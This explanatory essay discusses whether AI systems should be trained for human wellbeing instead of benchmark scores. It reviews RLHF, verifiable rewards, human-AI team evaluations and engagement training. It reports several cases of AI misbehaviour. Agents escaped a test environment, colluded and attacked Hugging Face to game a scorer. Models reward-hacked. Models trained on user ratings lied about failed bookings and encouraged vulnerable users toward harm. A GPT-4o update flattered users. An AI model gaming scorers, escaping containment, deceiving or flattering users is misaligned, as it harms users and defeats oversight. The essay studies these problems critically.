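# Training AI to serve human wellbeing instead of winning tests: the case, the candidate objectives and their problems

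## What are AI systems trained to do now, and what is being proposed instead?

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude get their behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, to increase a measured quantity called the training objective. Developers mostly choose objectives that a machine can score or a person can judge quickly, such as how well the model predicts text, which of two answers a rater prefers, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Some researchers now argue that these are the wrong targets for systems that people consult about their marriages, health and careers. They want developers to build such systems to improve people's wellbeing, or at least to judge them by whether they do. Wellbeing here means how well a person's life goes for that person.

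Each current objective is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what developers care about. Proxies are often good enough, but they tend to stop tracking their targets once someone optimises them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. How much this matters depends on how each proxy affects a model, and the proxies are used at different stages.

### How a model is made

AI models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Training adjusts the weights to raise log p(next token | text so far), summed over all the text. This objective penalises bad guesses and strictly speaking involves no reward, but it already has odd effects on behaviour. A freshly pretrained model given the line "What is the capital of Peru?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because the web is full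 of quizzes, where one question often follows another. The choice of text matters too. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Joel Lehman and the coach Amanda Ngo, describes a hypothetical model that has learned viral persuasion from Twitter and very little positive psychology. Companies building on that model would find persuasive apps easier to make than supportive ones, so more persuasive apps would reach the market, and sooner.

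Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of good examples, often written by experts. After training on enough questions with answers, it replies "Lima".

Most of the training that follows is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the methods differ in where it comes from.

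In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's choices. Raters see two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. Paying people to rate every answer produced in training would be too expensive, so developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict the raters' choices. It usually gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%. The preference model's scores then serve as the reward.

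*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this affects behaviour with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Raters comparing replies prefer comforting ones such as "They're probably just busy", which is fine as a single answer. Over several weeks, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, but raters who see one exchange at a time won't mark them down for that.

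The problem lies more in the question raters answer than in the training method. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference methods are not technically tied to any particular values. They would work just as well with the preferences of therapists, an approach Lehman and Ngo suggest trying.

A verifiable reward uses an automatic check instead of raters, such as whether a final answer matches a known solution or code passes a set of unit tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests try 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct function passes and earns a reward of 1. So does a function that only checks whether the year divides by four, although it gets 1900 wrong. Training reinforces whatever produced the pass. Very often that is careful work, since checking one's steps helps get code to run, but it can also be a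 wrong rule that the tests fail to catch. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames recent misbehaviour by AI agents on this sort of gap between what a lab wanted and the measure of approval, engagement or task completion that training increased. He offers part of the explanation as a suspicion and acknowledges that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

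Developers also train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, the model criticises its own drafts against an explicit list of principles and rewrites them, and the rewrites become training data. For example, suppose one principle is "help the user reach their own decision", and a user asks whether to leave a job. If the model first drafts "Yes, resign", it then rewrites the answer to ask about savings and what has gone wrong at work. After training on many such examples, the model tends to start with the questions. In a further step, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles and supplies the preference labels that human raters would otherwise give. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that such lists can include virtues as easily as prohibitions, though in practice they still lean towards safety constraints.

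Somebody has to write the list, just as somebody writes the unit tests and the instructions to raters. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, argues that in machine learning a human always chooses the objective function, and that the choice expresses preferences. This weakens the objection that the wellbeing proposal would bring values into a neutral technical process, but it leaves open whether wellbeing is a good choice. An outsider can rerun a unit test to see whether the code passed, but it is much less obvious how they would check that a conversation improved somebody's life.

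### What a test does to a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Critics who say AI is "trained to win tests" can mean three different things.

They may mean that the test score is itself the reward in training. In the leap-year exercise, for example, training updates the model's weights directly from the score on each attempt.

Or they may mean that developers use the test to choose between versions of a model. A lab trains many variants with different data and settings, runs them all through the same benchmarks and keeps the best. The scores aren't used to update the weights, but they help decide which model is released. This puts much weaker pressure on the model than a reward does. Picking one version out of twenty by its score can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the test into the product, while a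 reward acts on every attempt in a training run. But labs make such choices repeatedly, about data as well as finished models, so the information accumulates.

Companies also compete on public test scores for customers, investors and prestige. These tests, known as benchmarks, can redirect a whole field. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In 1987 a speech-to-text benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the AI methods of the day could not beat plain statistical ones. The article credits that result with helping to bring on a long slump in interest and funding. The money and people came back after 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of image classification.

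Public scores also shape what people count as progress. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, complained that a handful of tests had come to stand for general abilities such as "visual understanding", which no finite set of labelled pictures could represent. They did not deny that benchmarks are useful, but questioned their construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that machine-learning researchers conventionally call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. That convention gives little credit for skills a system can only show when working with people, such as asking a clarifying question or teaching the user something.

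One set of mathematics problems could do all three jobs, though careful developers keep the problems they train on separate from those they report results on. The distinction matters for reform because changing one job may not change the others. For example, a new public benchmark for wellbeing does not at first change how any model is rewarded in training, but if companies start competing on it, some will be tempted to train for it.

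### The proposal and where it came from

Concern about AI objectives predates chatbots. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, criticized what he called the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and a machine pursues it. Russell argued that people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will do damage through whatever they leave out. His example was a social-media algorithm that pursues clicks and learns to get them by manipulating users' preferences. Greater intelligence does not correct the objective, just as a self-driving car that becomes a better driver will not start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17.

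In his book *Human Compatible*, from which the article came, Russell proposes a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. The formal version is the assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it does not fully know. The wellbeing proposal shares Russell's diagnosis but makes wellbeing the replacement objective.

In a 2024 essay in The Gradient, Lehman and Ngo argued that profit, research novelty and engagement were driving AI development, with little explicit attention to whether people's lives were going better. They found no agreed theory of wellbeing but thought work could start anyway, because most theories share many ingredients, such as close relationships, meaningful work and a sense of growth. Their programme ran from public discussion of what people want, through measuring AI's effects, to training and deployment.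 They wanted many measures of wellbeing but said none should become a direct optimisation target. That restriction is hard to maintain because a public score can easily become a training reward.

By 2026 the idea had split into several proposals, the least ambitious of which is to change what developers evaluate. Kulveit and colleagues would score a person and an AI working together on the quality of their joint result, what the person learned, whether the person relied on the AI to the right degree, and how well the two recovered from misunderstandings. They expect this to rank models differently than solo benchmarks do, partly because of work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising an AI's accuracy on its own could make the human-AI team worse off, since people had trouble predicting a more complex model and knowing when to trust it. Testing with real participants is slow and expensive,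 so they would keep ordinary solo benchmarks as the first screen, use simulated partners for quick iteration, and save real participants for systems close to release.

Other groups have built tests of flourishing itself. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) put 1,229 questions to models across seven dimensions of life, from close relationships to material stability, and combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. A model with 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh would have an ordinary average of about 79 but a geometric mean of about 66. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had a language model judge whether each showed particular helpful or harmful behaviours. Both projects score how models behave, not what happens to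 users afterwards, so the assumption that good behaviour in a simulation leads to better lives for real people still has to be tested.

A more demanding version would change what the AI is rewarded for. Anderson and colleagues ask providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term wellbeing rather than for approval of the next reply.

The most sweeping version changes the purpose of the whole process. Laukkonen and colleagues, among them researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want flourishing to become a technical target alongside the prevention of harm. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) extend this demand to companies and economies. They propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, modelled on return on investment. It compares how much better people fare with a system than they would have without it against the resources, risks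 and forgone alternatives. An employer considering an AI scheduling tool would count the effects on staff's health and friendships as well as the hours saved, under a rule that a gain in one dimension cannot offset a serious loss in another.

Ruan and colleagues call flourishing a "governing objective function" for AI but say their measure is not ready to serve as a reward function. These statements are consistent only if "objective" means a standard by which boards, regulators and the public judge AI, rather than a number that training tries to increase. No one has yet calibrated the weights in their equations against data or tested the scheme in a field trial.

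### What the advocates would leave alone

Hardly anyone in this literature wants to throw the tests away, although the slogan "wellbeing instead of tests" suggests it. Anderson and colleagues regard immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarising, retrieval and coding, and limit their argument to emotional support and life advice. Kulveit and colleagues say standalone evaluation should stay, and give the example of a driverless car, which absolutely needs it. Ruan and colleagues consider measures of capability and safety necessary but insufficient, and Laukkonen and colleagues offer their agenda as a complement to safety work.

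Acemoglu also distrusts narrow metrics, but rather than training AI for wellbeing, he recommends something close to the opposite, with simpler metrics that are harder to game and models that stay within well-defined domains such as legal work. Gans argues that such restrictions would stifle experimentation and leave discovery to a few.

The advocates disagree about where tests should stop being the deciding measure. Anderson and colleagues draw the line by subject, with coding on one side and relationships on the other. Kulveit and colleagues would ask what the human partner learned even when the job is ordinary work. The subject of a request may be a poor guide, since help with an essay is a writing task for an office worker with a deadline but mostly a chance to learn to write for a student. In the simulated conversations that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues scored, learning and skill development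 was the weakest area, with models showing the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of evaluations and avoiding the undesirable ones in only 16.3%.

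## What does training for tests and competitions get right, and what does it get wrong?

Even advocates of a wellbeing objective would keep tests for coding and driverless cars, with good reason. A decent test lets a developer find out quickly and cheaply that a model is wrong, which is rarely possible when the model gives marriage advice. Critics make four main complaints about training that relies on tests: it pushes developers towards replacing people, it teaches models to cheat, its scores often don't measure what their names suggest, and it neglects whatever nobody can score. All four have some merit, but only some have much to do with wellbeing.

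### What a checkable reward is good for

Where automatic checks exist, training on them avoids the flattery that critics dislike in models trained on people's approval. A human rater may well prefer a friendly, confident, wrong answer to a blunt correct one, but a program that runs code or checks a proof line by line gives the same result however politely the model presents its work.

Objectives of this kind have also done people a lot of good. Since 1994 biologists have run a contest called CASP, in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round by a wide margin, and DeepMind later released about 200 million predicted structures for free, which researchers use in work on drugs and vaccines. AlphaFold has been this useful even though its developers trained it to predict the positions of atoms, not to care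 about human flourishing. In mathematics, AI systems now settle questions that had been open for decades, often with proofs that a computer can check, but the benefit to most people's lives is much less direct. Progress in software probably benefits people more directly than progress in mathematics, but less directly than protein prediction.

Capability matters for wellbeing too. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together needs the right answer, and a warm tone won't make up for a wrong one.

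Tests also help hold AI developers accountable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most benchmarks are public and reproducible, and that clear scores show policymakers how well models perform and researchers which problems remain unsolved. If a company instead announced that its chatbot had improved its users' lives, it would be judging its own product.

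All of this depends on having a good check and on comparing the model with the right thing.

### Replacing people or working with them

People have compared machines with humans, each working alone, since at least 1950, when Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" that a machine wins if nobody can tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that focusing too much on making machines imitate humans could leave most people worse off.

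His argument starts from bargaining power. A machine that does what a worker already does is a substitute for the worker. If the machine instead lets the worker do something new, it is a complement, and the employer still needs the worker, who can insist on a share of what worker and machine produce. Building machines that imitate workers therefore tends to move income, and with it political influence, to whoever owns the machines. A government could share the proceeds, but people whose work nobody needs would be in a weak position to object if it later stopped doing so. The trap is that people who have lost their power have no way to improve their situation.

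Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less value. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and plenty of clay pots, but their medicine would still have been bloodletting. They would have lived much worse than people do now, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

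Tests influence automation mainly through researchers, who like to copy human skills because a skill that people have is clearly possible. Businesses have other reasons to automate. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and it is easy to measure whether a machine does a familiar task more cheaply. US tax law also taxes labour much more heavily than equipment. A new benchmark would not change labour costs or tax law, so if Brynjolfsson is right about the causes, better tests can remove only part of the incentive to automate.

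Other economists doubt that the two kinds of technology are so easy to separate. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap*, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied that "one person's substitute is another's complement". Translation software may take work from a translator but let a small pottery sell abroad for the first time. Brynjolfsson accepts that the boundary is blurry but thinks the overall direction still matters.

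In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose fixing the tests by scoring people and machines together, which they call a centaur evaluation. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists what the designer has to decide: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The pair's performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing the model may use and L is the minutes of human time.

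Suppose an accountant working alone for an hour finds 60% of the errors in a set of books, a model alone finds 75%, and the two together find 85%. The model adds 25 points to the accountant's score, and the accountant adds 10 to the model's. A rival model that finds 80% alone but only 82% with the accountant would score higher than the first model on an ordinary benchmark but lower on this one. The designer can also vary L to measure how much another ten minutes of the accountant's attention improves the score.

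Kulveit and colleagues have sketched a possible first study. It would compare four ways of fixing real faults in open-source software: a developer alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two working at different times. Besides counting repairs and hours, researchers would check how often people accepted good suggestions and overrode bad ones. They would also give participants problems to solve unaided before and after, to see whether working with the AI had made them more or less skilled.

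*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) showed how these tests could have different winners. It modelled a person who sees a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it, then either accepts it or does the job personally. In the main setting, a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and doing the job subtracts 0.5 for effort. The person never makes a mistake, so doing the job is always worth 0.5. Accepting a recommendation that has a probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so accepting makes sense only when p is at least 0.75.

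Suppose two imaginary models each handle 100 cases. The first is certain and right about 50 cases and 70% confident about the rest, of which it gets 35 right, so it is 85% accurate. The person accepts the 50 certain recommendations and does the other 50 cases, so the pair scores 50 + 25 = 75. The second model is certain and right about 64 cases and guesses at the other 36, getting 18 right, so it is only 82% accurate. But the person has just those 36 cases to do, and the pair scores 64 + 18 = 82. The first model's extra accuracy was in cases that the person redid anyway.

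The experiments were less encouraging than the argument. On an artificial dataset built to resemble this kind of case, training a simple model for the team's benefit raised the expected payoff from 0.524 to 0.606, even though the model became less accurate. On four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the expected payoff, which includes credit for the model's confidence in the right answer, mostly rose, but the payoff from the decisions themselves fell on all four. Training a better partner was difficult even with a simulated user who knew exactly how far to trust the model.

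Research with users suggests that how people and AI work together matters a good deal. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and Chan in which language models helped non-experts when the models commented on people's drafts, but hurt experts when the models wrote the drafts. Testing the models alone could not have shown this. But the results of such studies vary with the participants' skill, including their skill at using AI. The Stanford group is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

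A high team score doesn't guarantee wellbeing either. An accountant and a model can catch every error in the books while the accountant comes to hate the job. The simplest team scores measure only output. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure satisfaction and people's sense of control, which brings their proposal closer to measuring wellbeing.

### When models learn to chase the score

Acemoglu worries that training for narrow scores harms a model's overall behavior. Labs train one large model for coding, then legal work, then advanced mathematics, adjusting the same weights each time. He suspects that each round involves a type of overfitting, in which the model picks up the quirks of its exercises along with the skill, and that these quirks then distort its performance elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares today's best models to cars with impressive engines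 and faulty steering and brakes. He adds that social media companies did their damage through the same preoccupation with growth and a few numbers.

His main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was running agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a benchmark of hacking problems. Some of them escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that a fault in the benchmark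 had made impossible, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the motive slightly differently, as an attempt to look up solutions, but it too treats reward hacking as a main cause. In a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the incident, elaborate attempts at cheating became more common and training reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. Its models had never before solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. The episode gained the agents nothing. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, and continued because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it.

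This is good evidence that models can learn to pursue a score even when this harms other people. It is weaker evidence for Acemoglu's theory of overfitting, because the model may simply have learned to cheat from exercises that rewarded cheating. OpenAI lists other causes, including the enormous amount of reasoning the agents did and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. One fairly easy fix would be to give models credit for reporting that a task looks impossible.

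A wellbeing objective would not obviously have helped, because training for wellbeing also needs a scorer, and agents that will attack a company to find out how one scorer works might do the same for another. Acemoglu's own remedy, simpler metrics that are harder to game, at least follows from the diagnosis.

### What the scores measure

A score can mislead even when the model doesn't cheat. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles describing the benchmarks offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

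Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a serious gap because a lead of three or four points on a 100-question test may be luck. A model that would get 80% right in the long run will usually score between 72 and 88 on such a test.

The choice of questions also limits what a score can show. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can cope with awkward ones. Yet AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Stanford HAI's *Smart enough to do math, dumb enough to fail* describes an effort to improve evaluation using psychometrics, the branch of psychology that tries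 to measure hidden qualities such as intelligence. Wang, one of the researchers involved, thinks benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well but not underlying traits. That seems fair, and a benchmark that claimed to test only specific tasks and knowledge would largely avoid this criticism.

Companies can also choose which scores the public sees. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covered.

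Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. With ten identical models, the highest score averages about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by around 100 points, a lead that on the Arena's scale normally means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. The researchers also inflated a score this way on the real leaderboard.

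Most of these problems can be fixed. Organisers can require companies to publish every result, and benchmark designers can report error bars and use more realistic tasks. The findings also don't particularly support wellbeing as an alternative. Bean and colleagues single out tests of AI alignment for often measuring concepts with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness", and "flourishing" is hardly easier to define.

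### Work that nobody can grade quickly

The last complaint is harder to address. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that can be specified precisely, graded automatically, and run quickly and cheaply. If training favours the same tasks, models should improve at them and lag at everything else.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from their project CRUX, in which they studied whether AI agents could do research.

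For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the team gave agents the central questions of two high-quality, unpublished AI papers and had the papers' original authors grade the results. According to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. After more than a hundred hours examining the agents' logs, the team concluded that the agents lacked judgement.

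Two papers are a small sample, and a single round of tests can't show that a gap is growing. The CRUX team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives another reason to wait before drawing conclusions. It tested 12 models from a three-year period on one task, reproducing a piece of research. When the results were judged only as useful or useless, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but finer scoring showed a steady trend that had been visible years earlier. The earliest attempts were so far off that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable. The boundary between checkable and uncheckable work therefore moves as models improve.

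Some of the skills that tests leave out are easier to score than others. Most tests give no marks for asking the user a question, but a designer could easily fix that by adding problems whose answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. Research judgement is harder to score because it can take months or years to learn whether an idea was any good. Advice about how to live has the same difficulty, and the person who took it can't go back and try the alternative.

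### Would better tests be enough?

Some critics want to keep the competition but change what the labs compete at. In The Regulatory Review's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a public benchmark made of problems whose solution would clearly help people. The name responds to Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent and very difficult benchmark. A model might have to detect early diabetic eye disease in scans with over 95% accuracy, design three antibiotics within a year that work against resistant bacteria, or predict local flash floods six hours ahead with 90% accuracy. An independent consortium would choose the tasks and keep updating them. Labs already compete to top leaderboards, and Frazier wants to direct that effort toward these problems. He concedes that no benchmark is immune to gaming but expects complicated real-world problems to be harder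 to game than narrow technical ones.

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, made a similar proposal in 2025, based on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. In a poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, people ranked ending hunger as the top priority among the goals. Yet only 3.6% of the 13,592 projects in a database of AI work on the goals dealt with hunger, compared with 36% for industry and infrastructure. Aspen Digital wants food-security experts and community representatives to design benchmarks with AI researchers. The aim is to influence what researchers choose to work on, since a good score on a popular benchmark makes it easier to publish and win grants.

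If the trouble is that labs work on the wrong problems, Frazier's exam could well help without any new kind of training objective. A prestigious test has redirected the field before, and most of Frazier's targets are as easy to check as anything labs compete on now. But passing the exam wouldn't help anyone by itself. A patient benefits from a model that reads eye scans only if a clinic uses it and somebody provides the treatment. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI may speed up drug discovery but leave clinical trials as slow as before.

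One of Frazier's targets shows where this approach becomes difficult. He suggests that models should write six-month learning plans that raise students' results by an average of two grade levels. Scoring a plan properly requires following real students for six months and comparing them with others who didn't get it. A lab could do this for a finished model, but not for each of the thousands of attempts in a training run. It would again have to train on a quicker proxy, such as another language model's rating of the plan.

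Training a chatbot to pass these exams would also do little for someone who asks it every evening whether their relationship is going well. That conversation has no answer key, and the quickest thing to measure is whether the person liked the reply.

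## Is a satisfied user a better-off user?

Asking people whether they liked an answer costs almost nothing and works on any subject, including personal ones such as love. Most chatbots have a thumbs-up button or something similar. Companies can also track engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. Training on these signals makes chatbots more popular.

People are good judges of whether an answer is clear and addresses their question, but they are less able to judge whether it will do them good, because they usually react within seconds, before acting on it. Training on their reactions therefore tends to encourage sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery that the facts do not justify.

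### How a heart becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on "love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The team chose hearts anyway, partly because users who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

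The researchers took a million of the chatbot's replies, a tenth of which had received hearts, and trained a small language model to predict whether a reply would get one. A reply without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user hated it or just never used emojis. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users.

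The predictor then supplied a reward, as a preference model does in RLHF. For each message, training reinforced the best-scoring of four replies. The team also trained for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

Nobody in this process finds out what happened to the user. Suppose someone asks whether to lend their brother-in-law $5,000. They may react with a heart to a warm, encouraging answer that evening and not learn for a year whether they will get the money back. The answer has also just influenced the person rating it. If it persuades them that the loan is a good idea, they will naturally think it was good advice.

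### What models learn to do for approval

Meta tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million messages each. The lighter weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and the heavier weight raised it by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million messages. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and more goodbyes. Users often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. This led to a fairly harmless kind of reward hacking, in which the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lighter weight and 2.8% with the heavier one. The most heavily trained version sometimes answered gibberish by wishing the user a fantastic day and saying goodbye several times in a row.

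Other changes matter more to people who want advice. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the lighter weight and 16% with the heavier one. Han and colleagues also found that their predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave the chatbot lower scores for correctly refusing requests. They relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

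A goodbye may earn a heart, but it hurts engagement by ending the conversation. Meta has pursued engagement more directly with the AI characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. Trained raters compared how engaging replies were, and a preference model based on their choices supplied most of the reward. In week-long tests of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch, seven raised both the breadth of engagement (roughly, how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much they did so, among those who used them at all). The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

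The failed version had looked like the best. On conversations from real users, the preference model rated its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, yet breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that the preference model overrated. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Nie and colleagues also decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward. Users often didn't press thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question but did when they got a concrete answer, so the ratings favoured long answers over useful questions. People also tended to press it at the end of a chat, when they were being polite. The team still used predicted ratings to help choose training examples, where inaccurate ratings could do less damage.

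Meta judged these characters on engagement, safety and how well they kept to their assigned personalities. On the engagement measures, a lonely user who chats longer every evening counts as a success, whether the chats help that person make friends or take the place of friends.

Training a model on user approval can teach it to lie to users or encourage harmful behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, it played a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some of them gave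 good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users open to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to pick them out from clues in the conversation and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training can reward a model for targeting even such a small group. Suppose sensible advice earns an average rating of 0.6 from everyone, while encouragement earns 0.9 from the vulnerable 2% and 0.1 from the rest. Encouraging everyone would lower the average to about 0.12, but encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else sensible advice would raise it from 0.600 to 0.606. A developer would hardly notice that difference, but training scores each conversation separately, so it rewards the targeting every time a vulnerable user turns up. Using paid raters is a little safer,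 because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it.

Remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations mostly stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing wrong.

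When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapist model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But a model can evidently talk about a user's wellbeing while its training rewards something else, which matters for anyone who wants AI to pursue wellbeing.

None of these users were real, and the researchers had designed the vulnerable ones to be gullible. The result held even when they hid the description of them as gullible from the model. Still, it only shows what training can do and doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

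### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with real people. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

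The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, explained that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger.

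Adding a new reward can weaken an old one, even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer loses 3 points on the old reward and gains 5 on the new one. If the new reward counts half as much as the old, the flattering answer still has a net loss of half a point. If the two count equally, it has a net gain of 2 points, and training starts to reinforce flattery.

Before the release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, but they hadn't been explicitly told to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's automatic tests didn't detect it either. Users who tried the new version in comparison tests liked it, so the company went ahead. Because the model had been trained partly on user approval, testing whether users liked it was unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem.

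The explanation is OpenAI's own, and the update included several changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble the ratings caused. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that the company blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The users' complaints also count against the idea that people simply love flattery, though people may enjoy each compliment before they tire of being flattered.

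### What agreement does to people

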